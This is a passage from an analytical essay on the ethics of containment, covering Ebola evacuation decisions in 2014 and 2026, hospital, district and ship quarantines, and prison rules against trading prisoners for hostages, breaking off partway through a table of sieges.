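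Sheik Umar Khan, Sierra Leone's leading specialist in haemorrhagic fevers, had tested positive a few days before the Americans. He went to an MSF unit at Kailahun, which had a course of ZMapp in its freezer. ZMapp was a mixture of antibodies that nobody had yet given to a person. Doctors from MSF and the World Health Organization (WHO) consulted outside experts and decided not to use it. According to the *New York Times*, they feared that if Khan died after taking it, people would think foreign doctors had killed him and would trust the treatment units even less. Khan reportedly never learned that the drug was there. The course went to Liberia, where doctors gave it to Brantly and Writebol. Officials also discussed flying Khan to Europe, but he died on 29 July before a flight took place. Accounts of the delay conflict, and it is not clear that anybody formally refused to evacuate him.

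The case of Olivet Buck, who ran a health centre in Freetown, is clearer. In September Sierra Leone's president asked the WHO to pay for her evacuation and said a hospital in Hamburg was ready to receive her. The Associated Press reported that the WHO declined. The WHO evacuated only staff it had deployed itself, and it offered Buck the best available care in Sierra Leone. She died on 13 September.

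The WHO's rule concerned who was eligible and who would pay. The WHO's reasons did not include the risk of spreading Ebola to Germany, and Hamburg had already admitted an infected WHO epidemiologist, a Senegalese man, on 27 August. The rule had some logic, because there were very few planes, and if one doctor had been given an exception, it would have been hard to refuse hundreds of others. But containment cannot justify the rule, and would not have been a reason against sending Buck to a prepared ward.

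Nobody can know whether evacuation would have saved Khan or Buck. Martin Salia, a Sierra Leonean surgeon with the right to live in the United States, was evacuated to a hospital in Nebraska that November after more than a week of illness and died within two days of arriving.

### How evacuated patients fared, and whom they infected

In *Clinical Management of Ebola Virus Disease in the United States and Europe* (2016), Timothy Uyeki and colleagues reviewed all 27 patients treated in the United States and Europe during the West African epidemic. Five (18.5%) died. According to *Anti-Ebola therapy for patients with Ebola virus disease*, a systematic review, about 74% of patients in West Africa died at the start of the epidemic and 31–37% later.

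The gap exaggerates what evacuation achieved. Patients had to survive until a plane came, so the count leaves out people like Khan who died waiting. Most of those evacuated were health workers of working age, who recognised their symptoms and got tested early. Uyeki's group also found that 85% received experimental drugs, usually more than one, so nobody can separate the effect of the drugs from that of ordinary hospital care. That care was certainly far better than in West Africa. *Ebola virus disease and critical illness* describes patients on ventilators and kidney machines, and concludes that prepared hospitals can provide both safely. The West African figures are also uncertain, because some studies lost track of more than half their patients.

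The fall from 74% to the thirties took place in West Africa's own treatment units. The review tentatively attributes it to finding patients earlier and giving them better supportive care. Better local care helped most of the people inside more than evacuation could have.

*The risk of global Ebola virus spread is low* (Van Zandvoort, Procter and colleagues, 2026) lists every confirmed case outside Africa linked to an epidemic up to May 2026, excluding laboratory accidents. Of the 28 patients, 25 arrived infected and three caught the virus from one of the others.

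| How the patient travelled | Patients | Died | People they infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical evacuation after a positive test | 21 | 4 | 1 nurse, in Spain |
| Ordinary flight, with symptoms during or after the journey | 4 | 1 | 2 nurses, in the United States |

All three nurses recovered. The Spanish nurse had treated an evacuated missionary in Madrid. The two Americans had treated a man in Dallas who had flown in from Liberia before he had symptoms. An emergency department had initially sent him home with a fever. The other three ordinary travellers were health workers who reported their symptoms promptly. Neither they nor the seven patients evacuated to the United States infected anyone.

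Was evacuation worth the risk? If the 21 evacuees had died at the later West African rate, seven or eight would have been lost instead of four, and at the Moyamba rate about twelve. Allowing for the healthier mix of patients, suppose that each flight saved 0.15 lives on average. Against that stands one infection in 21 flights, which at the evacuees' own death rate costs about 0.01 lives per flight. Evacuation was then right unless it also risked a wider outbreak. If such an outbreak would kill 50 people, the limit is

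(0.15 − 0.01) / 50 = 0.0028

or about 3 in 1,000 per flight.

Twenty-one flights without an outbreak cannot show that the risk is that low, since they are statistically compatible with a risk as high as 13%. How the infections happened is better evidence of a low risk. Every person infected outside Africa was a nurse or other health worker treating a known Ebola patient, and none of them passed the virus on. Even the Dallas case, which doctors handled badly, did not spread beyond the hospital. An outbreak from an isolation ward would require several failures in a row, so the true risk is very likely under the limit.

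Infected workers may still travel on their own if no one will move them. In May 2014 a nurse at a health centre in Koindu, Sierra Leone, fell ill and set out by public transport for the hospital in Kenema. She became too sick to continue and died at another health centre on the way. Three of the health workers who admitted and treated her there fell ill and died, according to *Understanding the Emergence of Ebola Virus Disease in Sierra Leone*. Her journey led to more deaths than all 21 evacuations combined, not counting the deaths of the evacuees.

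### Recruiting people to go in

The entry problem, that people may refuse to go in if nobody will fetch them out, was already visible in the 1995 Ebola outbreak in the Congolese town of Kikwit. Muyembe asked a group of doctors who was ready to go into quarantine with the patients. "Nobody looked at me", he recalled. After a few minutes, a young doctor stood up. Muyembe warned him that he could not leave for at least 48 hours. The doctor agreed, and so did the nurses.

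In 2014 the Ebola response needed thousands of foreign doctors, nurses and technicians. Aid organisations complained that they could not promise recruits a flight home if they became infected, because commercial air ambulances mostly refused Ebola patients and few governments would commit in advance to helping.

The most direct evidence comes from Australia. In October its government declined to send medical teams, saying that a flight home would take about 30 hours and that no country nearer to West Africa had agreed to treat infected Australians. In early November Britain promised to care for them as it would for its own citizens, and within days Australia agreed to pay a company to staff a British-built treatment centre in Sierra Leone. Opposition politicians and doctors had also been pressing the government to act, and the evacuation problem may have been partly an excuse, but the timing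 suggests that Britain's promise mattered.

Other governments tried to solve the same problem by providing better care nearby. The United States opened a 25-bed unit near Monrovia's airport in November 2014 for health workers with Ebola, and Britain set aside beds for them at Kerry Town in Sierra Leone. Both admitted local and foreign staff. A good unit nearby matters a great deal to recruits because it can begin treatment without waiting for a plane.

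The European Union agreed in October 2014 on a system for evacuating international health workers of any nationality. The European Commission's emergency centre in Brussels would match each patient with an aircraft and a hospital bed offered by a member state. An air rescue service in Luxembourg later used EU money to adapt planes for these evacuations. The United States commissioned a sealed container that could carry four patients in a cargo plane. After the Dallas infections, it also paid for a network of specialised hospitals.

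Officials openly justified these arrangements as a way to get people to volunteer. But the number of foreign staff rose in late 2014 for several reasons, including more money, military help and pressure from the United Nations. The record suggests that an assured way out helps recruitment, but nobody has measured how many people it brought in.

### Who was offered a way out

No such system existed for most of the infected health workers, who were citizens of the three affected countries. Critics called this abandonment by nationality. Foreign and local staff had worked in the same wards and caught the same virus, but only the foreign staff were flown out.

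German hospitals took a Ugandan doctor and a Sudanese laboratory technician as well as the Senegalese epidemiologist, so nationality does not fully explain who was evacuated. Each of them had been sent into the outbreak from elsewhere by an organisation. An employer can fairly argue that it owes the most to the people it persuaded to go, and that breaking its promise to them would not have saved any Sierra Leoneans.

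That is a good reason to keep the promise, but not to make it only to foreigners. Buck's government had also asked her to keep working, and patients depended on her at least as much as on a visiting doctor. Foreign staff had more bargaining power. A nurse in Atlanta or Sydney could refuse to go until someone guaranteed a flight, while a nurse in Freetown was already there and had to earn a living. The entry problem therefore largely explains who received promises, but it doesn't show that the others deserved less.

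Flying out more than 800 people, mostly one at a time, was never possible. A fairer system would have had to allocate a few flights by lottery or medical need, or spend the money on treatment units that admitted everybody. The treatment units would probably have saved more lives. But the critics' complaint is still valid for the actual system, in which officials left a prepared bed in Hamburg unused while Buck was dying.

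### Congo, 2018 to 2026

By the next large outbreak, in eastern Congo from 2018 to 2020, local treatment had improved enough to make evacuation less important. Responders vaccinated hundreds of thousands of people with a later version of the vaccine that the Hamburg scientist had received in 2009. In a trial in Congo, about a third of the patients given either of two new antibody treatments died, compared with about half of those given ZMapp. One of the two treatments came from the blood of a survivor of the Kikwit outbreak, whom Muyembe had sent to the United States in 2004. None of the 3,470 people whom van Zandvoort and colleagues count as infected in the 2018–2020 outbreak carried Ebola out of Africa.

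Much of that progress does not apply to the outbreak that began in May 2026, because those vaccines and drugs target a different species of the virus. The Bundibugyo species, now spreading in eastern Congo, had no licensed vaccine or treatment in November. Vaccine trials are under way, according to allAfrica's *The DR Congo's Ebola Crisis Revives an Old Ethical Question* (2026). *Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak Updates* (Langtree, 2026) lists two antibody treatments and a drug for people recently exposed that researchers had prepared for trial by late summer. By 2 December there had been 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to the WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

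European governments have kept evacuating their own people and sometimes others. On 1 October an infected European MSF staff member was evacuated to the Netherlands (allAfrica, *Un membre de Médecins sans frontières infecté par Ebola évacué*, 2026). In November Britain flew an infected doctor to an isolation unit in London (Department of Health and Social Care, *UK citizen returned from DRC for specialist Ebola care*, 2026). The UK Health Security Agency described the flight as part of a "duty of care" to people serving in high-risk places.

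The United States reversed its earlier practice of bringing exposed Americans home. When the White House heard in May that Americans in Congo had been in contact with the virus, it directed that none would come home for treatment, a senior official told Reuters. *How Trump’s America First policy hit the Ebola response in Congo* (Abutaleb, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least three of the country's 13 biocontainment centres had already agreed to take two doctors, so a shortage of beds was not the obstacle. Peter Stafford, who was infected, went to Berlin, where his condition became life-threatening before he recovered, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Zustand von Berliner Ebola-Patient war lebensbedrohlich* (2026). Patrick LaRochelle, whom the United States had flown home after an exposure in 2018, went to Prague and turned out not to be infected. In July Germany took a second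 infected American, a logistics worker for Samaritan's Purse, according to ABC News' *2nd American infected with Ebola in DRC evacuated to Germany* (2026).

The administration also built a 50-bed quarantine camp for Americans on an air base in Kenya. allAfrica's *Ebola is Back. So Are The Double Standards* (2026) reports that a Kenyan court ordered the camp to close temporarily because of the risk to the public in Kenya, which had no confirmed cases at the time. Seven aid workers still spent time there in July, according to ABC News' *7 Americans at US-backed Ebola isolation facility in Kenya, charity group says* (2026). Starting that month, the administration barred American citizens from flights to the United States until 21 days after they left Congo.

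Refusing patients who have already tested positive is much harder to defend than barring travellers who might be infected. Someone who feels well can board a plane with the virus and later infect others, as happened in Dallas. Van Zandvoort and colleagues estimated that there would be 0.17 cases outside Africa for every 1,000 in the outbreak, counting such travellers and anyone they infect. At 12,550 cases that would mean about two, although people from eastern Congo may travel less or more than West Africans did. When patients have already tested positive, doctors know to isolate them, and none of the seven evacuated to the United States in 2014 and 2015 infected anyone. Sending patients to Berlin instead shifted the small risk to hospital staff from Americans to Germans.

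The change also comes closest to testing the entry problem, because it removed an assurance that volunteers had come to rely on. Franklin Graham, who heads Samaritan's Purse, told Reuters that the share of Americans among staff at the charity's treatment centres in Congo had fallen from 80% to about 20%. Nineteen of the more than 50 people Reuters interviewed said that the threat of treatment abroad and the 21-day rule had dramatically slowed the flow of American volunteers. By October the Kenyan camp, which had cost about $70 million, was empty, according to ynet's *11 שנים הוא חי בקונגו. כשנחשף לאבולה, נאלץ לטוס לפראג* (2026).

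Graham opposes the policy, and the falling share of Americans could partly reflect the hiring of other staff. For most volunteers, the certain burden was a longer absence, since three weeks of quarantine after a typical month in Congo lengthens the commitment by about three-quarters. Graham said the cost of deploying each professional had more than doubled. The infected Americans did receive care, so the drop in volunteers cannot show how many people would refuse if they expected to be left to die. It does suggest that a much milder deterrent, a longer absence and the prospect of falling ill far from home, is enough to keep many of them away.

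Congolese health workers do most of the nursing, and none of these evacuation policies was written for them. In June some were treating Ebola patients without pay, according to the South China Morning Post's *Congo’s health workers treat Ebola without pay as WHO seeks resources* (2026). They are already in the outbreak area, but they can still stop coming to work. Staff at the Kenema hospital where Khan had worked did so in August 2014, when they went on strike over pay and conditions.

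## Sealing off a district, a hospital and a ship in epidemics

The doctors and nurses who went into Ebola wards had some choice about crossing the barrier. In a mass quarantine, the authorities draw the barrier around people who are already there, most of whom did not volunteer and many of whom are healthy. *Quarantine* means confining people who may have caught a disease, while *isolation* means confining people known to have it. Sealing off a whole building or district mixes the two groups, so some people may catch the disease only because the barrier is shut. Unlike closing a watertight door, which adds no water to the compartment, sealing off a hospital may add to the infections inside it, and officials have to count those infections among the harms of containment.

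### West Point, Monrovia, 2014

West Point is a crowded seaside district of Liberia's capital, with about 50,000 residents according to Quist-Arcton's *Liberia Lifts Ebola Quarantine Monrovia Slum* (2014). In August 2014, residents stormed a building there where the government was holding suspected Ebola patients. WGBH's *Calm after Ebola storm* (2014) reports that 17 patients fled and that people carried off mattresses and blankets that might have been contaminated. On 20 August, President Ellen Johnson Sirleaf had the district sealed for a planned 21 days, the longest Ebola normally takes to cause symptoms.

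Onishi (2014) reported in the *New York Times* that the army had pressed for the cordon. Johnson Sirleaf's health officials and international Ebola experts had advised against it. They argued that nobody could manage a quarantine on that scale, especially under military command, and that it might spread the disease further.

Residents woke to barricades, with little assurance about anything except how long the cordon was meant to last. VOA reported that they feared losing their food and water. Lewis Brown, the information minister, described the cordon as a way to get the community "the help they desperately need". Rice and water arrived over the following days, but people had to crowd into long queues to collect them, which was risky because the disease spreads by touch.

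On the first day, security forces helped the district's commissioner, Miatta Flowers, move her family out, according to The New York Times' *Liberia’s Military Tries to Remedy Tension Over Ebola Quarantine*. Onlookers were furious, and some threw rocks at the police while others tried to push through the checkpoint. The security forces opened fire, wounding two young men and shooting Shakie Kamara in the legs. Kamara, who was 15 by most accounts, bled to death while Monrovia's main hospitals were barely coping.

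The government lifted the cordon on 30 August, after ten days. The health ministry had recommended this, according to Avrupa Times' *Ebola quarantine lifted on Liberia's West Point*, so the officials whom the president had overruled at the start helped to end the cordon. Some residents said they had won. Brown still said it had been right to contain a possible outbreak.

Nobody knows how the cordon affected the number of infections. Time reported that the health ministry had failed to give concrete figures for suspected or confirmed cases in West Point, and reporters described residents bribing their way past the guards. If the cordon was necessary, ten days was too short, because many people infected just before 20 August would still have felt well on the 30th. But the virus was already circulating elsewhere in Monrovia, so sealing off one district could protect the rest of the city only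 a little. For that reason, opening it early was probably right, and the health officials had the stronger argument from the beginning.

### Hoping Hospital, Taipei, 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus, reached Taiwan in March 2003. For five weeks it seemed to be under control. Then a laundry worker at Hoping, a municipal hospital in Taipei, fell ill. CDC's *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, a May 2003 report, describes how he stayed on duty with a fever, slept in the basement and spent his free time in the emergency department. By the time his doctors suspected SARS, an estimated 10,000 patients and visitors and 930 staff might have been exposed to the virus.

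The hospital reported seven infected staff on 22 April. Officials traced and quarantined 61 of their colleagues, but ten more cases appeared within a day, none of them among the 61. This failure of tracing was the best argument for closing the whole building.

Control Yuan's *調查報告*, an investigation report by Taiwan's government watchdog, describes how city and national officials agreed on the morning of 24 April to close the hospital, starting at 1 p.m. that day. The order kept all patients inside and recalled all staff. Taipei Times' *April 20 to April 26* (2020) reports that it affected over 1,000 people and was meant to last two weeks. Officials had agreed on a set of instructions in meetings but had no concrete plan.

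On the first afternoon, the city sent the hospital sleeping bags, toiletries and meals for 900 people, and the next day it arranged beds elsewhere for more than 400 staff to use after their shifts. On 26 April it announced that staff nursing SARS patients could leave to rest after seven days of eight-hour shifts, and would be free after another 14 days of observation. It also proposed bonuses of NT$10,000 a day for doctors and NT$3,000 for nurses, roughly US$290 and US$90.

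These offers did little about the main complaint, which was that people who felt well were sharing a building with the infected. They hung signs from the windows asking for separation. One said they did not want to "wait for death". A nurse tried to jump from the eighth floor before colleagues stopped her. In a letter that Taipei Times (2003) quoted, another nurse accused the government of murder and demanded the right to quarantine at home.

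That report counted 32 missing health workers on the fifth day, about 3% of the staff. Most therefore obeyed, although television pictures suggested a general revolt. One reason was fear of punishment, since the city threatened to prosecute "deserters". In The Reporter's *The SARS Doctors*, three doctors recall that some doctors shut themselves in a corner of the hospital to watch DVDs, while nurses on the worst ward kept working and asked for nothing. One patient killed himself while his wife, who had stayed to keep him company, waited for her test result.

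Chou Ching-kai, a surgeon, was at lunch when a nurse phoned to tell him about the order. He looked up the WHO's guidance, which recommended ten days of home quarantine for suspected cases, and stayed at home with his family. He reported to the hospital on 1 May under threat of arrest. The city later dismissed him, and he was also fined and banned from practising for three months.

On 26 April the national government changed course and decided to move SARS patients to other hospitals. The transfers began the next night. By 8 May, 81 SARS patients had left, and the last staff went to quarantine housing that day. The first employees to complete their quarantine left one housing complex on 19 May (Taipei Times, 2003), after 25 days instead of the two weeks originally ordered.

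By 22 May doctors had linked 137 probable cases and 26 deaths to exposures at Hoping. Later counts are slightly higher, and The Reporter gives 31 deaths, including seven staff. Cases inside kept rising after the closure, but SARS symptoms can take ten days to appear, so many of those infected had caught it before 24 April. The surviving figures don't show how many people caught it because they were locked in.

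The city defended the closure by pointing out that Taipei never had a community outbreak like the one in Hong Kong's Amoy Gardens, a housing estate where more than 300 people fell ill. The national health department replied that it had never planned on "sealing the hospital". It said it had meant to close Hoping to the public, house the staff elsewhere and bring them in to work in shifts, and it blamed the city for not producing an evacuation plan.

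Other evidence supports some kind of barrier. CDC traced clusters at eight more hospitals to Hoping, and many seem to have begun when a patient with unrecognised SARS went home or moved to another health-care facility. According to the Control Yuan, some of those transfers took place before the closure, so closing the hospital earlier would have prevented more of them. *SARS Transmission and Hospital Containment* (Gopalakrishna, Choo and colleagues, 2004) compares three strategies that Singapore used in its own hospitals. It concludes that an outbreak discovered late may require closing a whole hospital, while staff can handle one discovered early by moving exposed people out or isolating them where they are.

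Officials might have handled Hoping as they handled Jen Chi, a private hospital in Taipei. After tests confirmed an outbreak at Jen Chi on 28 April, they moved nine suspected patients out by midnight, began transferring uninfected staff to a veterans' hospital the next day, and had emptied the building by 30 April. A physician writing in Taipei Times (2003) praised Jen Chi's single rooms and warned that keeping healthy and sick people together at Hoping "might kill everyone inside". Jen Chi was an easier case because it had 174 staff and officials had just learned from Hoping's troubles. Even so, officials were probably right to close Hoping to the public, but keeping everybody inside for days was probably a mistake.

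### The Diamond Princess, 2020

The cruise ship Diamond Princess reached Yokohama on 3 February 2020 with 2,666 passengers and 1,045 crew. A passenger who had left the ship in Hong Kong had tested positive for the virus that causes COVID-19. Japan ordered a 14-day quarantine on board from 5 February and moved people who tested positive to hospitals on land. The authorities later also took ashore some passengers over 80, some with other illnesses, and some whose cabins had no windows (Medley, Marston and colleagues, 2021, *Use of US Public Health Travel Restrictions during COVID-19 Outbreak*).

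Passengers had a release date, a cabin and meals at the door, and they mostly stayed put. The crew who brought the meals shared cramped quarters with few single rooms, so nobody could isolate them properly. By 18 February there were 531 confirmed cases, including 17% of passengers and 6% of crew. New cases were by then falling among passengers but rising among crew. About 19% of those on board eventually tested positive, and at least 13 people died.

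Japan ended the quarantine on 19 February, as promised. The United States did not accept that the passengers were safe, and barred Americans who had stayed on the ship from commercial flights until they had been off it for 14 days without symptoms or a positive test. Of 44 people whom American officials monitored after they left the ship, two later tested positive. When people inside are still infecting each other, each new exposure restarts the quarantine period, so an authority can promise a safe release date only if it can also keep them apart.

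The United States had already offered to evacuate its citizens. On the night of 16 February, about 330 people left the ship for two chartered planes. While they waited in buses on the tarmac in Tokyo, officials learned that 14 of them had tested positive. The State Department had promised that nobody infected would board, according to a *Washington Post* report reprinted in the Press Herald. The department and a senior Trump administration health official wanted to fly the 14 home anyway. The CDC objected that they might infect the other passengers, but it was overruled. Snopes' *Who Allowed 14 People with Coronavirus on a Plane to US* (2020) notes that the CDC had earlier said it would keep anyone who tested positive off an evacuation flight.

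The 14 flew behind plastic sheeting, and nearly all the passengers then spent 14 days in quarantine on military bases, so the risk to the American public was small. The risk to the other passengers is harder to justify. The 14 could have stayed in a good hospital in Japan, though far from home. Their lives did not depend on the flight, and the healthy passengers had boarded the buses relying on a promise. But all of them had already sat together on the buses for hours, and any delay would have kept them there longer. Epidemiologists quoted in ABS-CBN's *'Never-ending nightmare'* called the decision difficult. The health agency's position still seems stronger.

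Models disagree sharply about how much the quarantine on board achieved. *Systematic Review on Outbreaks of SARS-CoV-2 on Cruise, Navy and Cargo Ships* summarises a model by Rocklöv and colleagues in which the basic reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune, fell from 14.8 to 1.78 after the quarantine began. In that model, 79% of those on board would have caught the virus without any measures, so the measures prevented 2,307 cases. But if everyone had left the ship on 3 February, there would have been only about 76 cases in total.

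*A Network Dynamics Model for the Transmission of COVID-19 in Diamond Princess* gives a less favourable estimate. In its simulations, starting isolation once ten people were infected cut the total from 1,445 cases to 1,380. The two models represent different measures, and this one's totals are about twice the real outbreak, so neither estimate is very reliable. *The contribution of asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections to transmission on the Diamond Princess* supports a real effect, reporting that transmission dropped after passengers went to their cabins and again after 10 February, when the crew changed how they mixed.

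The models give more consistent results for evacuation, which helps most when it comes early. Influenza ships in 1918–19 fit the same pattern. *How effective were Australian Quarantine Stations* estimates that taking people off the troopship Medic prevented about 18 infections, but that doing so on the Boonah, where the outbreak was at a different stage, made almost no difference. Rocklöv's figure of 76 assumes that Yokohama could have found separate rooms on land for 3,700 people in a day, but Japan had no such rooms ready. Landing the oldest passengers first, as Japan later began to do, was more realistic and would have protected those most likely to die.

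### Eyam, 1665–1666

People who argue that a community can maintain a cordon by consent usually cite Eyam, a village in Derbyshire. In the familiar story, plague arrived from London in a box of clothes in 1665. The following June the rector, William Mompesson, persuaded the villagers to shut themselves in to keep the disease from reaching their neighbours. The Earl of Devonshire arranged for food to be left at the boundary, and the villagers paid with coins dropped in vinegar or running water. Of 330 villagers, 259 died.

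*A Dreadful Heritage* (Wallis, 2005) calls this account "largely a fiction". The direct evidence is three letters by Mompesson, a later copy of the parish register and some tombs. Most of the rest comes from William Wood, a nineteenth-century local historian who said he was recording oral tradition. The Public Domain Review's *William Wood’s The History and Antiquities of Eyam (1848)* adds that no original source mentions the village choosing its own quarantine.

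Outsiders may have imposed Eyam's isolation. The historian Paul Slack notes that many English towns and parishes at the time were under similar cordons and received food in exchange, and Sheffield paid constables to keep people away during the sickness at Eyam. Eyam was a poor mining village that bought in much of its food, so its neighbours had leverage. Even in Wood's account, the isolation began eight months after the first deaths.

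Mompesson sent his children to Yorkshire before the cordon began. Plague killed someone in 22 of 51 households with one taxed hearth but in only one of six with more, which suggests that richer families may have left too. With only six such households, the difference could easily be chance.

Estimates of the death toll have also fallen. Leslie Bradley showed in the 1970s that no more than half the villagers died and that about 64% of families escaped the plague. No one knows whether the cordon saved anyone outside. The earliest printed account, from 1702, credits Thomas Stanley, the previous rector, with protecting nearby towns, so people have long believed that someone contained the plague. But plague often died out in one parish without reaching the next, and fleas and rats could cross the village boundary. Because it is doubtful that the villagers consented, Eyam cannot show that consent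 holds a cordon.

### Consent or supplies?

Some cordons hold and others end in riots. The difference might be whether the people inside agreed to the cordon, or whether they get food, care and a release date.

| Place | Consent | Food and care | Separation from the infected | Release date | What insiders did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Point | None | Late and disorderly | None organised | 21 days; lifted after 10 | Clashes on the first day; some got out |
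| Hoping | Staff had agreed to nurse, not to live there | Food and bedding the same day | By floor, incomplete | Two weeks; at least 25 days for some | Most staff obeyed; protests and escapes |
| Diamond Princess | None | Meals to cabins, hospital for the sick | Good for passengers, poor for crew | 14 days, kept by Japan | Passengers mostly stayed in their cabins |
| Eyam | Disputed | Food at the boundary, in later accounts | Church services outdoors | None | Most seem to have stayed |

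Consent does not explain how calmly people reacted to confinement in the modern cases. Nobody asked the passengers of the Diamond Princess for their consent, yet they were the calmest of the three groups. The staff of Hoping protested loudly, although they had at least chosen to work with the sick.

Supplies explain people's reactions better, though not fully. A release date alone is not enough, since West Point's residents had one from the start and still rioted. People inside Hoping Hospital had food, bedding and a release date, but protesters there asked to be kept apart from SARS patients. The Diamond Princess passengers had food, bedding, a release date and a door they could close. Protection from the other people inside may be the most important thing an authority can supply, because without it healthy people expect to catch the disease if they obey an order to stay.

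Fairness probably matters too. West Point's riot broke out when officials let the commissioner's family through. When officials make an exception for the well connected, everyone else can see that they could have been exempted too.

Three modern cases can't settle the question, and the ship is hard to compare with the other two. Its passengers were surrounded by water, so they would have found it hard to leave however they felt. They were also mostly well-off foreigners whose governments were negotiating for them, while West Point's residents had good reasons to distrust soldiers. The cases do show that people inside a cordon can obey it without having agreed to it, at least for two weeks.

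### Least restrictive means, reciprocity and speed

In 2002 the Canadian physician Ross Upshur set out four principles for justifying public health measures, and writers on the ethics of quarantine still use them. A measure must prevent harm to others, and officials must explain it openly. They must also use the *least restrictive means*, confining people no more than controlling the disease requires. Under the fourth principle, *reciprocity*, society owes help to people who bear a burden to protect others. This can include food, medical care, compensation for lost wages and protection from stigma.

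Chou, the surgeon who had stayed at home, challenged Taiwan's quarantine law in the constitutional court. Judicial Yuan's *J.Y. Interpretation No. 690* (2011) upheld the law. The court accepted that compulsory quarantine deprives people of their freedom and so must pass a strict test of proportionality. It held that quarantine passed because there was "no other less restrictive alternative" and it also protected the life and health of the people confined.

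Both reasons are weak when applied to Hoping. The government had already ordered home quarantine, a less restrictive measure, for thousands of exposed people, including discharged patients and visitors who had been in the hospital at any time since 9 April. Staff were a harder case, because many had been closer to the infected and someone had to look after the patients. People inside Hoping were also poorly protected in the first days.

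Nobody at the time had the numbers needed to tell whether keeping people in the building or sending them home would do less harm. Suppose 1,000 exposed people are inside and 5% of them are incubating the virus. If everyone goes home and each incubating person infects an average of 0.5 relatives, 25 relatives fall ill. If everyone stays together and this raises the risk to each of the 950 healthy people by three percentage points, about 29 more of them fall ill. The totals are close, although the relatives could go on to infect more people outside. Separate rooms elsewhere would do less harm than either option, and Taiwan began using them within days.

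The ruling did not require a court order before quarantine. The court answered critics that controlling an epidemic depends on acting quickly, and that a health agency can weigh the medical facts faster and better than a judge. Four justices dissented, and one of them, Tzong-Li Hsu, objected that the ruling let officials take away people's freedom without judicial scrutiny.

The need for speed is a good reason to seal a place without a hearing on the first day. At Hoping, ten new cases had appeared outside the traced group in 24 hours, and a hearing would have given exposed people time to scatter. Advance notice of a cordon also gives people a reason to leave before it closes. But the need for speed does not excuse keeping a barrier shut for two weeks without review. A judge or an independent doctor could have examined the Hoping order on the third day, by which time the national government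 was already changing it. Speed also did not require Johnson Sirleaf to reject her health officials' advice on West Point, since four days passed between the raid and the cordon.

Reciprocity towards people in quarantine also helps containment. CDC noted that some SARS patients in Taiwan may have hidden their contact with an affected hospital because they feared stigma or getting their friends and families quarantined. People who expect a cordon to be harsh have reason to conceal an illness, just as a laboratory worker has reason to keep quiet about a needle-stick. As in Kydland and Prescott's model, the policy people expect later changes how they behave early on, and here firmness makes the crisis worse. People would report cases sooner if quarantine had a reputation for being decent.

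The Taiwanese court upheld the law but said it should set a maximum length for quarantine and establish procedures, prompt remedies and adequate compensation. During COVID-19, Taiwan isolated and quarantined people on a large scale for three years without a controversy as fierce as the one over Hoping. The legal scholar Shin-Rou Lin nevertheless finds the rules fragmented, and reports concern that the COVID-19 measures weakened the rule of law compared with the quarantine the court had approved.

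## Prisons that will not open the gate for hostages

Many prison systems announce that they will not let a prisoner out in exchange for a hostage, even if the hostage may die, because prisoners can learn the rule before they decide whether to take one. During the SARS outbreak, fear of quarantine led some people in Taiwan to hide an exposure, but no rule could change what the virus did. The prison rule only forbids letting the prisoner out, so staff may still try to free the hostages by talking or by force.

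### The written rule

The US federal rule, *Hostage Situation Management* (1996) in the Code of Federal Regulations, was still in force in July 2026. It forbids negotiation over releasing the captors, giving them weapons, exchanging hostages or granting immunity from prosecution. It also states, "Captive staff have no authority and their directives shall be disregarded."

New Mexico has a similar rule, and recruits sign a form that includes it. The form, in the New Mexico Corrections Department's *Employee Orientation* (1995, last reviewed in April 2026), contains the sentence "A staff member taken hostage has no authority, regardless of his or her rank." Under the rule, the department will not trade keys, transport or escape for hostages. The department also promises freed hostages at least three days of paid leave.

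Officials publish the rule because it cannot deter prisoners who have never heard of it. *Hostages*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, requires that all prisoners, visitors and staff be told that "Hostages will not be recognized for bargaining purposes." *Institution Awareness*, a web page from the state's prison department (CDCR), tells volunteers about the "no-hostage" policy.

Telling staff about the rule when they are hired lets them refuse the job, which makes the rule fairer to them than one they discover in captivity. But their consent is limited, because under the Massachusetts Department of Correction's *Personnel Orientation* (2021), new employees receive the hostage policy during their first week, when many will already have left another job. Prisoners can also be taken hostage by other prisoners, and they have not agreed to the rule.

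Staff lose their authority when they are taken hostage because they may be speaking under threat. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Hostage Situation Management* (1996) explains that the Bureau considers captive staff to be under duress, whatever their position. If a captured warden could still order the gate opened, prisoners could get out by capturing the warden. The Iowa Department of Corrections requires similar wording in the instructions for every post, so officers have already been told to ignore such an order.

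The federal rule also separates negotiating from deciding. Negotiators carry messages but cannot grant anything, and the warden does not ordinarily speak to the captors. A negotiator can then truthfully say that he has no power to grant a demand, and the person who has that power does not have to hear the hostages plead.

### Removing the reward

Suppose a prisoner who takes hostages has a chance q of getting out, and values getting out at V. He may also gain something else, B, such as publicity, better conditions or a transfer. Against these he has to set the cost C, which includes a longer sentence and the risk that police will shoot him. Taking hostages is worthwhile for him if

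qV + B > C

If he believes that the gate will stay shut, q is close to zero. Refusing immunity keeps C high, and refusing weapons and more hostages stops the captors from getting stronger during the siege. But the federal list barely changes B, so it does little to deter prisoners who want to be heard or moved. C is also small for someone who already expects to die in prison.

Once prisoners have hostages, officials may prefer to open the gate even though this invites more sieges, which is time inconsistency in the strict sense. Apart from deterring sieges, keeping the gate shut also protects people outside, whom escaped prisoners may hurt. *A Guide to Preparing for and Responding to Emergencies in Correctional Facilities*, from the US National Institute of Corrections, makes protecting the community the first priority of every prison and jail, even during an emergency.

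Opening a prison gate is also less likely to save the people inside than opening a watertight door. Captors who leave usually want to take hostages with them, because otherwise the police would have little reason not to shoot.

Some authorities allow exceptions. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Hostages Policy* forbids staff even to consider letting a prisoner escape with a captive employee, but lets the sheriff or undersheriff personally approve an exception. This is sensible if officials think a siege might justify opening the gate, for example one with dozens of hostages and a single captor who is not very dangerous. The drawback is that prisoners can learn from the policy which officials they need to frighten into approving an exception.

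### Four sieges

No captor got out of prison in any of the four American sieges below. Officials made other concessions, and what happened to the hostages varied widely from siege to siege.

| Siege | Length | What the captors were given or offered | What happened to the hostages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attica, New York, 1971 | 5 days | An offer to meet 28 demands, which they turned down | 10 died when police retook the prison |
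| Huntsville, Texas, 1974 | 11 days | Clothing, helmets and an armoured car that they never reached | 2 killed; the rest survived |
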